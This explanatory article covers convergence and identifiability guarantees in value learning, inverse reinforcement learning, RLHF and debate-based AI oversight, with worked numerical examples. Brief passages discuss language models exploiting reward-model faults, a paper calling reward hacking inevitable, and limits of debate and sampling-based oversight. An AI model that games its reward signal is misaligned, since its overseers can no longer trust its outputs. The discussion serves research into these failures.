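# Infinite-data and convergence guarantees in value learning and AI oversight

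## What a guarantee in the limit says, and which systems it is about

An asymptotic guarantee is a mathematical result that holds in the limit, as some resource such as data, time or computing power grows without bound. Such results are common in two neighbouring fields of AI research, value learning and AI oversight. Value learning tries to have a machine work out what people want from what they do, say or choose. AI oversight tries to check what AI systems produce, including work that people can't easily judge unaided. A typical theorem in either field is that the learner ends up with the right answer given enough demonstrations, training or computation. Real systems stop short of the limit, and they learn from data that somebody gathered in limited time and with their own habits. How useful the theorem is for these systems depends on how much is enough and on what happens before that point.

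### A decision process small enough to solve by hand

Most of the theory uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to states or actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

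*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, uses an example with five squares in a column. The top and bottom squares end the episode. The agent stands on one of the three squares in between and can move one square up or down. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0, so the best policy is always to move down.

A square's value depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the square next to the goal is worth 1, the middle square 0.9 and the one above it 0.81. From the middle, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up 0.729, because the detour takes two extra steps. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the reward, so both moves from the middle are worth 1 and the shorter route has no advantage. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the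 interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

Value iteration computes these values as the limit of a repeated process. It starts from any guess and, in each sweep, replaces the value of every state with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the worst case, bringing the error below a hundredth of its starting size takes 44 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99. On the five squares, starting from zeros, three sweeps give the exact answer. This is about as good as an asymptotic guarantee gets, since both the end point and the speed are known, but it assumes that somebody has written down the reward function.

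### Learners that start without the reward function

Nobody can reliably write that function down for most of what people want. Murphy gives the cobra effect as an example. A government in India paid for cobra heads to reduce the number of cobras, and people began to breed them. The count of heads was a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the real aim. The systems below all try to get the reward, or a judgement used in its place, from people.

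Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's observed behaviour. Suppose the expert walks down the column from every square. A reward of 1 at the bottom explains this, but so does a reward of 2, and so does a reward of 0 everywhere, since all policies are then equally good. Murphy notes that infinitely many reward functions fit any expert. A common remedy is to assume a noisy expert, who follows each possible path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and then to pick the reward function that makes the observed paths most likely.

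A Bayesian learner of values assigns a probability to every candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a version called the assistance game, in which human and machine share one reward function that only the human knows. The machine's uncertainty then gives it a reason to ask. Suppose the machine is on the middle square, γ is 0.9, and it thinks the goal is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Guessing is worth 0.45. Taking one step to ask, getting a true answer, and then walking to the correct end is worth 0.81. Asking remains the better choice until the machine is 90 per cent sure where the goal is. Computing the probabilities of the reward functions exactly is usually infeasible, so some proposals train a neural network to approximate them.

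Developers of language models mostly use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People (or sometimes another language model) see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A neural network called the reward model learns to score each answer so that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a person preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 means 73 per cent and a gap of 3 means 95 per cent. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The score is again a proxy, and the language model can overfit to it, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which this training started.

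The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. It is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's new probability and its reference probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time from a fair coin is 0.37 nats, but the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

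All of this relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as the answers get longer and more technical. Researchers have therefore proposed oversight schemes in which AIs help people judge AI output. The best-known is debate, a game in which AI systems argue over an answer before a judge. Its designers hope that honest and accurate answers will win. The theory concerns the game's equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term "asymptotic guarantees" in this area.

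### Convergence, with a coin

A coin lands heads with some unknown probability p, and the obvious estimate of p is the fraction of heads so far. For a coin that is close to fair, the typical error of this estimate (the standard error) is 0.5/√n after n tosses, which is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000.

Brown University's *APMA 1650 Lecture 32* (2023) defines an estimator as consistent if, for every positive tolerance, the probability of missing the true value by at least that much goes to 0 as the sample size n grows. Mathematicians call this convergence in probability. It applies to each n separately, so at any one large n, the estimate is probably close to the true value.

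Almost sure convergence is a stronger property that concerns the whole run. With probability 1, there is a toss after which the estimate always stays within the tolerance. That toss depends on the tolerance and the particular run, as the definition in *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) makes explicit, so nobody watching the coin can tell whether it has already happened. Statisticians call an estimator with this property strongly consistent, for instance in lecture notes from Florida State University. The fraction of heads converges in both senses.

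The difference hardly matters for a coin, but it can matter for a system that acts. A machine might make a serious blunder on day n with probability 1/n, independently of other days. The probability of a blunder on any given day goes to 0, so the machine's behaviour converges in probability to blunder-free behaviour. But the probabilities sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the blunders never stop. The expected number between day 1,000 and day 1,000,000 is about seven. If the probability were 1/n² instead, the blunders would almost surely stop at some point.

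Neither definition includes a rate of convergence, which describes how quickly the error shrinks. The coin's error falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tosses, and one more correct decimal takes a hundred times as many. A finite-sample bound also includes the constants that a rate leaves out, and so limits the error after a stated number of observations, with a stated probability. One such bound is Chebyshev's inequality, which lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University use to prove that averages converge. For the coin, it limits the probability of an error of ε or more to at most σ²/(nε²), where σ² is the variance of a single toss and never exceeds 1/4. For ε = 0.05 and a variance of 1/4, the bound is 1 after 100 tosses, which gives no information, and 0.01 after 10,000. The bound is also loose. It requires 50,000 tosses to be within 0.01 of the truth with 95 per cent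 probability, when about 10,000 are enough.

This bound is uniform because the ceiling of 1/4 holds for every coin. Under pointwise consistency, the speed of convergence may depend on the unknown bias we are trying to estimate.

A learner can estimate well without acting well. Regret, the usual measure of how well it acts, is the total shortfall of its results against those of a stated comparison policy, often the best one in hindsight. For example, a gambler has two coins that pay 1 for heads, one with a 50 per cent chance of heads and the other with 60. Always tossing the worse coin gives an expected regret of 100 over 1,000 tosses. If the gambler instead tosses whichever coin looks better but picks at random one time in ten, the estimates for both coins are consistent. But the gambler keeps tossing the worse coin at least 5 per cent of the time, which adds about 5 to the regret every 1,000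 tosses. For the average regret to fall to zero, the random picks have to become rarer over time.

Murphy gives the best achievable worst-case regret for a decision process that has finitely many states and restarts after every episode. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this regret is of order √(HSAT), for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T total steps. The average regret per step therefore falls as 1/√T, like the coin's error. The restarts matter because a mistake in one episode can't spoil the next.

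Another kind of guarantee limits the number of bad episodes. *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (2020) uses a definition in which an agent is "probably approximately correct" if, with probability at least 1 − β, its policy is within α of the best possible in all but a stated number of episodes. That number may depend on the size of the problem and on α and β. The guarantee doesn't limit how bad the remaining episodes are or when they occur.

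### What goes to infinity, and what to ask about it

"In the limit" can refer to different resources, including data, interaction time, optimisation steps and computing power. Data can be demonstrations, comparisons or coin tosses. Interaction time is the number of steps an agent takes in its environment, which it changes as it acts. Optimisation steps are the adjustments that training makes to a network using the available data. Computing power limits how many sweeps of value iteration can be run, or how many hypotheses a learner can consider.

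More of one does not make up for a lack of another. No computer can squeeze a standard error of 0.005 out of 100 tosses. An IRL system that optimises perfectly on twenty demonstrations has converged too, on whatever reward best fits those twenty, quirks included. Engineers who say that a model has converged usually mean optimisation steps, and statisticians usually mean data, so a theorem about one can easily pass for a theorem about the other. (UK AISI's list of resources includes the quality of human data, which is not a quantity that grows by itself when one collects more.)

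The next question about any guarantee is what the limit point is. Suppose the person recording the tosses writes down one tail in ten as heads. For a fair coin, the recorded fraction of heads converges to 0.55, almost surely and at the usual rate. After 100 tosses, the error is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. After 10,000, it is ten standard errors, and a learner that treats the record as accurate is very confident of a wrong answer. Sometimes there is no single limit point, as with the rewards of 1, 2 and 0 that explain the same walk down the column.

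It also matters how fast the learner converges, and whether anyone can know that speed beforehand. The unit in which the theorem measures speed matters too, because ten thousand careful human judgements are much harder to collect than ten thousand coin tosses.

Even a fast rate of convergence doesn't determine what happens before the limit. An agent that explores the five squares by moving at random from the middle ends up at the top, with nothing, half the time. In a simulator it starts again, but an agent that can't restart has fallen into a trap, a state that it can't leave and in which good results are no longer possible. Intermediate results can also be better than the final one, for example when a language model improves for a while and then starts to exploit the faults of its reward model. In that case the aim is to stop training early.

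Guarantees in the limit also differ in what they leave if the process stops early. For the coin, we still have an estimate and a fair idea of how wrong it is. Value iteration leaves a nearly optimal policy if the values are close enough to the optimal ones. A theorem about the equilibrium of a debate game is less helpful, because two half-trained debaters are not at an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't apply to them without a further proof about players who are only close to equilibrium.

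## Why consistency settles nothing about a single training run

A training run stops after some number of observations, and consistency alone puts no limit on the error at that point. Suppose a consistent estimator outputs Tₙ after n observations. For any number N, however large, we can build a second estimator that outputs arbitrary values for the first N observations and Tₙ from then on. The limit of a sequence doesn't depend on its first N terms, so the second estimator is consistent too.

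In the coin example from the previous section, N could be a trillion. An estimator that outputs 0.9 for the first trillion tosses and the fraction of heads after that still converges to the true probability of heads, but someone who stops after a million tosses gets 0.9 whatever the coin. Its error is also of order 1/√n, the same as for an estimator that uses the fraction of heads from the start. This order only requires the error to stay below C/√n for some constant C, and a C of one million is large enough to cover the first trillion tosses. A bound therefore distinguishes the two estimators only if it states the constant.

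Nobody would choose to use the second estimator, but it is consistent in the same sense as the first. Any reason to trust the output of a particular run therefore has to come from a property of the method other than consistency.

### Reichenbach, Salmon and the long run

Philosophers met the same difficulty in the problem of induction, the question of why past observations should be a guide to future ones. Hans Reichenbach agreed with David Hume that nobody can prove they are, and looked for a weaker defence of induction. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he compared our situation to that of a dying patient whose only hope is an operation that may fail.

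Briesen's *In Defence of Science* sets out the reasoning behind the comparison. Reichenbach's method, now known as the straight rule, takes the frequency observed so far as the long-run frequency. If 800 of 1,000 people who ate a death cap mushroom died, the rule puts the long-run death rate at 80 per cent. If the frequency settles down to a limit as cases accumulate, the straight rule eventually comes within any chosen distance of that limit and stays there. If it doesn't, there is no limit for any method to find. So the straight rule is never worse than its rivals and may be better.

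Briesen traces two objections to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, writing in 1966. The first is that after any number of observations, the observed frequency may still be as far from the limit as possible. The second is that infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee, because one can add to the straight rule any quantity that shrinks to zero. Suppose we add 1,000/n and cap the result at 1. After 1,000 mushrooms this rule gives a death rate of 100 per cent whatever happened, and after a million it differs from the straight rule by at most a thousandth. This is the replacement argument again, except that the change is gradual instead of sudden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) credits Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, with the general complaint that convergence as an aim is compatible with "any crazy behaviour in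 the short run".

Salmon himself had tried to rescue the straight rule. In *On Vindicating Induction* he added further conditions, including that a rule's results shouldn't depend on the language used to describe the evidence, and argued that the alternatives to the straight rule then lead to contradiction. Hacking, in *Salmon's Vindication*, found this conclusion remarkable enough to justify "recording some difficulties". Briesen concedes that we never know whether we have reached the limit, but doesn't think this makes the straight rule irrational, since science is open-ended and the rule will find the limit if any method will. That seems a fair answer for an inquiry that can always continue, but it is less help with a model that somebody trains once and then uses.

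### Can a demand on the long run restrict the short run?

Formal learning theory, the mathematical study of when a method of inquiry reaches the truth, offers a more interesting reply. Its standard example is an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all of them are black. The ordinary method, which answers "yes" until a raven of another colour turns up, converges to the truth. So does a doctored method that answers "no" for the first million black ravens and "yes" after that, unless a counterexample appears.

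The two methods differ in how often they may have to switch answers. The ordinary method switches at most once, when a white raven appears. The doctored one may switch after a million black ravens and again at the first white one. The philosopher Kevin Kelly compares this to reaching a town by a straight highway or by winding back roads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method that must converge with as few switches as possible may give no answer for a while, but any answer it gives has to be the simplest one that fits the evidence, in a precise sense of "simplest".

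Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, uses a related condition called stability, under which a method that has reached the true answer never abandons it. In the raven problem, convergence and stability together exclude every method that ever answers "no" after seeing only black ravens. Lin presents this as a reply to Rudolf Carnap, who objected in 1945 that long-run norms don't help with the short run we care about. The reply works because stability, though a requirement on the whole inquiry, also restricts the answers a method can give early on.

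It restricts that first day less than one might hope, though. A method that gives no answer for the first million ravens, and then follows the ordinary method, is stable and converges. Under Lin's definition, so is a method that answers "yes" throughout the first million observations even if the fifth raven was white, because it held no true answer that it could later abandon. (The condition on switches excludes this second method but not the first.)

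Stability is harder to guarantee when data involve chance, since a run of bad luck can always overturn a correct answer. Konstantin Genin's substitute for stability limits how far the probability of a correct answer may fall as the sample grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such a fall with a vaccine trial that has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working vaccine with 1,000 patients but an 80 per cent chance with 1,500. Limiting these falls is sensible, but it still allows long delays. Consider a test that calls every coin fair for the first billion tosses, then switches to a good test that meets Genin's condition and wrongly rejects a fair coin 1 per cent of the time. At the switch, the chance of a correct answer drops from 100 to 99 per cent for a fair coin, while for a biased coin it can't drop because it was already zero.

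### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Let θ be the unknown quantity, Θ the set of values it might have, and P_θ the probability of an event when the true value is θ. The estimator Tₙ is pointwise consistent if

for every ε > 0 and every θ in Θ, P_θ(|Tₙ − θ| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

It is uniformly consistent if

for every ε > 0, sup_{θ ∈ Θ} P_θ(|Tₙ − θ| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

The "sup", short for supremum, takes the worst case over all possible truths. Suppose we want an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Pointwise consistency guarantees a sufficient sample size N(ε, δ, θ) for each truth θ, while uniform consistency guarantees a single size N(ε, δ) that is sufficient for all of them. In the raven problem, as Lin notes, no method converges uniformly, because the first white raven can turn up arbitrarily late.

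Uniform consistency also still holds if we replace the first trillion outputs. N(ε, δ) usually rises to at least a trillion, but it still exists, so a useful guarantee has to tell us its value.

In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2003) point out that merely pointwise consistency is a problem in practice because the error bound depends on the unknown truth we are trying to find. Their main example of causal inference without experiments has two correlated variables, X₃ and X₄, and the question is how strongly X₃ affects X₄. The effect might be zero, because X₄ might influence X₃ instead. Two more variables, X₁ and X₂, can reveal the direction. If X₃ is the cause, X₁ and X₂ affect X₄ only through X₃, and the data will show this given enough observations.

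The number of observations needed depends on how strongly X₁ and X₂ are linked to X₃. The standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√n, so a correlation of 0.1 reaches two standard errors after 400 observations, one of 0.01 after 40,000 and one of 0.001 after 4 million. Nobody knows in advance how strong these links are, and no single sample size is sufficient for every possible strength, even if the effect of X₃ on X₄ is large.

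Zhang and Spirtes recover uniform consistency by assuming λ-strong faithfulness, which means that every correlation the causal structure does not force to be zero is larger than some fixed λ. Standard algorithms for finding the structure are then uniformly consistent without any change. Under a weaker assumption that allows arbitrarily faint links, the algorithms must be modified to return "no conclusion" more often.

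### A failed standard in causal discovery

The search for causal structure in data has since become its own field, causal discovery, and pointwise consistency is often the only statistical guarantee its algorithms have. The position paper *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) argues that pointwise consistency "has failed in its epistemic role", in the sense that it hasn't encouraged people to develop good algorithms.

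Part of their case is that the guarantee is easy to get. An algorithm called greedy equivalence search (GES) looks for the graph with the best score, where the score rewards fit and penalises extra arrows. It repeatedly adds the arrow that most improves the score, then removes arrows in the same way. GES is pointwise consistent, though on finite data it can get stuck on a graph that isn't the best. One can run GES alongside any other procedure for proposing graphs, however poor, on the same data and keep whichever graph scores better. This combination is also pointwise consistent, because with enough data the true structure (or a graph that the data can't distinguish from it) scores highest and GES finds it, so the other procedure's graph can win only if it is just as good.

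The trick resembles the replacement argument, but here it is used constructively. The consistency comes entirely from GES and the score, and adds no information about the new procedure. Kugler and colleagues therefore want researchers to stop shaping algorithms around consistency proofs. They cite XGES, a successor to GES whose designers kept the greedy phases to preserve the old proof. BOSS and FLOP, which search more broadly, improve substantially on GES. But these few related algorithms are fairly weak evidence for the broader claim that consistency held the whole field back.

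Their experiments show more directly that formal guarantees can be a poor guide to results on finite data. On random graphs with 50 variables and 1,000 samples, FLOP recovered the causal graph better than the algorithm DirectLiNGAM, even though the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions and FLOP's theory doesn't determine the direction of some arrows. DirectLiNGAM did better on graphs that form a simple chain, where FLOP has to guess many directions.

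Uniform consistency would be a stronger standard, but it relies on an assumption called λ-strong faithfulness. Kugler and colleagues point out that, for a common class of models, the cases that violate this assumption can make up a surprisingly large share of all possible cases, and that the share grows quickly with the number of variables and links. The assumption is also hard to test, because a correlation just below λ looks much like one just above it.

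### No rate holds for every distribution

For classification, a proof rules out any method that is both consistent and fast whatever the data are like. A classification rule learns from labelled examples to predict a yes-or-no label, and the Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with full knowledge of the distribution. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, note that some rules converge to the Bayes risk under every distribution, including one that divides the space of inputs into suitably sized cubes. But no rule converges at a specified rate under every distribution.

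*Consistency and nonparametric algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) states that for any learning algorithm and any sequence a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … of positive numbers that converges to zero and stays below a certain fixed constant, there is a distribution with zero Bayes risk under which the algorithm's expected error after m examples is at least aₘ, for every m. The sequence can fall as slowly as you like, so for some distribution the expected error is still at least 1 per cent after a trillion examples.

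The proof uses random labels, which the learner can't predict for inputs it hasn't seen. In a simple case, there are a billion equally likely inputs, each with a permanent label chosen by a fair coin. After a million examples, the learner has seen at most a thousandth of the inputs. The labels of the rest are independent of everything it has seen, so any rule gets half of them wrong on average, and the expected error is about 49.95 per cent. After a billion examples, 37 per cent of the inputs are still unseen and the error is about 18 per cent. To keep the error high for longer, we can spread the probability over infinitely many inputs, in ever larger and less likely groups, so that after m examples the unseen ones always have a total probability of at least 2aₘ. The average error over all possible labellings is then at least aₘ. A longer argument shows that a single labelling can be bad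 for every m at once.

In results like this, it matters whether the bad distribution is chosen before or after the sample size. In most of the bounds proved in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995), the bad distribution may change with the sample size. Devroye and Lugosi contrast these bounds with an earlier theorem of Devroye's, in which one fixed distribution makes convergence arbitrarily slow, at least along a subsequence of sample sizes.

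Real labels are rarely this chaotic, and a particular algorithm may converge quickly on real data. But the theorem means that nobody can derive a rate of convergence from the algorithm without also assuming something about the data.

### Rare failures

A finite-sample bound avoids these problems, but it can be correct and still too weak to be useful. Suppose a system passes a million independent tests without a failure, and the tests resemble its later use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1,000,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in a million, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Over a billion uses, the bound allows up to about 3,000 expected failures. A system with a failure rate of 1 in a million would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses, yet it would pass all million tests 37 per cent of the time. To lower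 the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, we would need about 3 billion clean tests.

The failure rate may also change as a system keeps learning. In the previous section, failures with probability 1/n never stopped and failures with probability 1/n² did. The totals show how little it means that a failure rate goes to zero:

| Chance of failure at use t | Expected failures in the first billion uses |
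|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1.64 |
| 1/t | 21 |
| 1/√t | about 63,000 |
| 1/ln t (from t = 3) | about 51 million |

All four chances of failure approach zero as use continues. When the chance is 1/t², the expected number of failures never exceeds about 1.64, and only about 0.001 of that comes after the first thousand uses. When it is 1/t, the expected number grows without bound, though slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in use. Even the total in the third row might be acceptable if each failure is a wrong word in a translation, but the total in the second row is already far too high if a single failure is a catastrophe.

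In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proves lower bounds for a related problem. People and AI systems start with different beliefs about the state of the world and exchange messages until their expectations about each objective roughly agree. Realistic agents can't compute each other's expectations exactly, so they estimate them from samples. Nayebi shows that when two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν (the sum of the differences between the probabilities they assign to each state), in some cases they need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can send even the first message. The result's title, "needle in a haystack", suggests why. If the beliefs differ over a single dangerous state with a probability of one in a million, it takes about a million samples to come across it.

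In one construction, ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states D, so the number of samples grows like e^D, which is about 485 million for 20 states. Even agents with unlimited computing power must exchange at least on the order of MK²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits under a class of protocols in which each bit of a message shifts the odds by at most a fixed factor. Here M is the number of objectives, K the number of agents and ε the tolerance. For fixed ν, this bound grows linearly with D.

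Nayebi concludes that rare, high-loss states get too little coverage and that reward hacking, the exploitation of faults in a reward function, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The bounds establish less than this. They show that bad cases exist, but a particular task may not contain one. Nayebi's practical advice is to concentrate oversight on "safety-critical slices" of the state space instead of covering it evenly. This can give much stronger assurance, but only if somebody knows where the dangerous situations are. Suppose they make up one use in 100,000. A million ordinary tests include about ten of them, and ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent in those situations, or about 2,600 failures in a billion uses. A million clean tests drawn entirely from the dangerous situations reduce that figure to 0.03.

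### What consistency is good for

Statisticians generally treat consistency as a minimum requirement, and it rules out some methods that look reasonable. Cesa-Bianchi describes a decision tree that learns by repeatedly making whichever cut reduces the error most. The inputs lie in two squares, and the labels in the larger one form a two-by-two chequerboard. No single straight cut through the chequerboard reduces the error, so the algorithm makes all its cuts in the smaller square, where each one brings a small gain. If the larger square contains 98 per cent of the inputs, the error never falls below 49 per cent, although three cuts there would classify everything in that square correctly. The example assumes that the algorithm knows the exact effect of every cut, so more data can't help. Trying to prove consistency would expose the fault, which a few experiments on easier data might miss.

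An inconsistent method can still be the better choice for a small sample. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 is a poor general method, but for a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, it has a lower mean squared error than the fraction of heads until about 2,500 tosses. The choice between them depends on the sample size and on what one already believes about the coin.

Stronger assumptions turn a convergence guarantee into a usable bound. Suppose a learner has a million candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and the labels contain no errors. The learner picks any rule that fits all n examples. A rule with an error rate above 1 per cent fits them all with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one such rule does is at most 1,000,000 × 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent after about 1,700 examples. The bound holds for any finite n, whichever candidate is right.

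A learner needs more data when it chooses from a richer set of rules. A common measure of richness is the VC dimension V, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Devroye and Lugosi prove that, even when one of the rules is exactly right, every learner needs at least (V − 1)/(12ε) examples in the worst case to get the error below ε with 95 per cent probability. For an error of 1 per cent, this is about eight examples per unit of V.

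If none of the candidates is right, the guarantee is only that the learner approaches the best one, at a rate of 1/√m, as Cesa-Bianchi notes, and that candidate may be bad. One can instead drop the list of candidates and assume only that the probability of a "yes" changes gradually as the input changes. The typical rate is then m^(−1/(d+1)) for inputs with d features, so halving the distance to the Bayes risk takes 8 times as many examples with two features and 2,048 times as many with ten.

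## What unlimited demonstrations reveal about a reward function

The estimators in the previous section can be very slow, but they converge to the right answer. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), many different reward functions may fit even unlimited data equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if we watch a demonstrator forever, the observed frequency of each action in every state that keeps recurring converges almost surely to its true probability. In the limit we know the demonstrator's policy exactly, and further demonstrations add no information.

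A quantity is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the data's distribution determines its value. Unlimited demonstrations identify the demonstrator's policy but usually not the reward function, because a whole set of reward functions, called the feasible set, would have produced that policy. Whether this matters depends on what the learner does with the reward function it picks.

### Changes that behaviour doesn't reveal

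A reward of 0 everywhere fits any behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 in an early paper on IRL. So does any other constant reward, provided the task never ends. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that this depends on how the demonstrator breaks ties. If we assume that the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action, then one with a constant reward would try every available action, and one who always takes the same path can't have a constant reward. This is a strong assumption, but getting it wrong does little harm when the aim is to find a good policy, because the learner may rule out some good actions but won't mistake a bad action for a good one.

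Other changes to the reward stay hidden even so. Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), which is 0 for states that end the episode, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

After discounting, the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. The total reward along any path therefore changes by −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

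In the column of five squares from the first section, entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 1 on the square next to the bottom, 0.9 on the middle square and 0.81 on the one above it. Under the shaped reward, every move down gives 0, including the move into the bottom square, and moving up from those three squares gives −0.19, −0.171 and −0.81 respectively. The original reward describes a person who likes the bottom, while the shaped reward describes a person who dislikes climbing, and no amount of watching the person in this column will tell us which reward is theirs.

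Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It changes the stakes but not the order of the options.

When a step's reward depends on the next state, redistribution over next states can change the individual rewards in any way that keeps each action's expected reward in each state the same. For example, suppose action a leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal chance, action b always gives a reward of 0.9, and later rewards are the same in every case. One reward function gives 2 for reaching state 1 and 0 for reaching state 2, and another does the reverse. Action a has an expected reward of 1 under both, so a demonstrator has the same reason to prefer it to b, and the demonstrations are identical.

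### Why an imperfect demonstrator reveals more

Most IRL algorithms use one of three models of the demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where value is the expected return if all later choices are optimal, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and accounts for the randomness of its later choices.

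The results of Skalse and colleagues for these models, with β and the size of the randomness bonus fixed in advance, come to this:

| Change to the reward | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Redistribution over next states | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Positive scaling | hidden | visible | visible |
| Other changes that keep the same best actions | hidden | visible | visible |

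Even unlimited demonstrations from an optimal agent can leave its ranking of the worse options unknown. Suppose a driver can brake, swerve or accelerate, and these are worth 1, 0.9 and −100. An optimal driver always brakes, but would also always brake if swerving were worth −100 and accelerating 0.9. If the brakes fail, the right action under one reward function is disastrous under the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every task with more than one state or more than two actions has pairs of reward functions with the same best policies but different rankings of the rest. An optimal demonstrator also never visits the states that it has good reason to avoid, so its behaviour provides little information about the rewards there.

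Noise helps identify the reward function because the frequency of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses. On the middle square of the column, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up 0.729. With β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator moves down 85 per cent of the time. Doubling all the rewards raises this to 97 per cent, so we can infer the scale of the rewards if we know β, which measures how careful the demonstrator is. If β is unknown, we can't infer the scale, because doubling the rewards while halving β gives 85 per cent again. A learner that only has to rank policies doesn't need to know the scale.

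For the maximum-entropy demonstrator, Cao and colleagues give the whole feasible set in one formula, for rewards that depend only on state and action. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, λ the weight of the randomness bonus and T(s′|s, a) the probability of moving to s′. Choose any number v(s) you like for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the value of each state:

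f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′.

So much freedom remains because the reward function has more unknowns than the policy can determine. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one for each state. Choices show how good the actions in a state are relative to each other, but they don't show how good it is to be in that state, or how an action's value divides between its immediate reward and what it leads to.

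### From the same task to a different one

This ambiguity is mostly harmless if the learner will act in the same task in which it watched the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate show that for a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator, every reward in the feasible set ranks all policies in the same order, so the learner can pick any of them and plan as well as if it knew the true reward. It can also outperform the demonstrator. If the demonstrator moves down 85 per cent of the time, the learner can infer that down is the better move and make it every time. For an optimal demonstrator who uses all the best actions, the feasible rewards at least agree on which policies are best.

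These results assume that the learner has the right model of the demonstrator and that the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Suppose the machine has better control than the person it watched, so that action a now leads to state 1 with probability 0.9. Action a is then worth 1.8 under the state-1 reward, which beats b, but only 0.2 under the state-2 reward, where b is much better. A learner that picked the wrong reward loses 0.9 in one case and 0.7 in the other, even though it predicted the demonstrator perfectly.

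Skalse and Abate give an example in which two reward functions produce the same behaviour in one environment and opposite behaviour in another. An agent walks on a slippery grid, where each step goes straight ahead or to one of the two neighbouring diagonals with equal chance. One reward function might give 1 for any step to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any step to the left. Another might give −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, choosing "right" has an average reward of 1 under both functions. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, its reward is 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

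Even a small change in the environment can do a lot of damage. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change at all, then for any number, some reward fits the old demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. In the two-state example, a reward of 101 for state 1 and −99 for state 2 also makes action a worth 1. If the chance of reaching state 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.51, a is worth 3. With the two rewards swapped, the same change makes it worth −1.

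The theorem covers rewards of any size. If we instead know beforehand that every payoff lies between 0 and 2, the same shift can only move the worth of a to between 0.98 and 1.02, and a remains the better action. A bound on the rewards gives some protection against small changes, but not against the change from 0.5 to 0.9.

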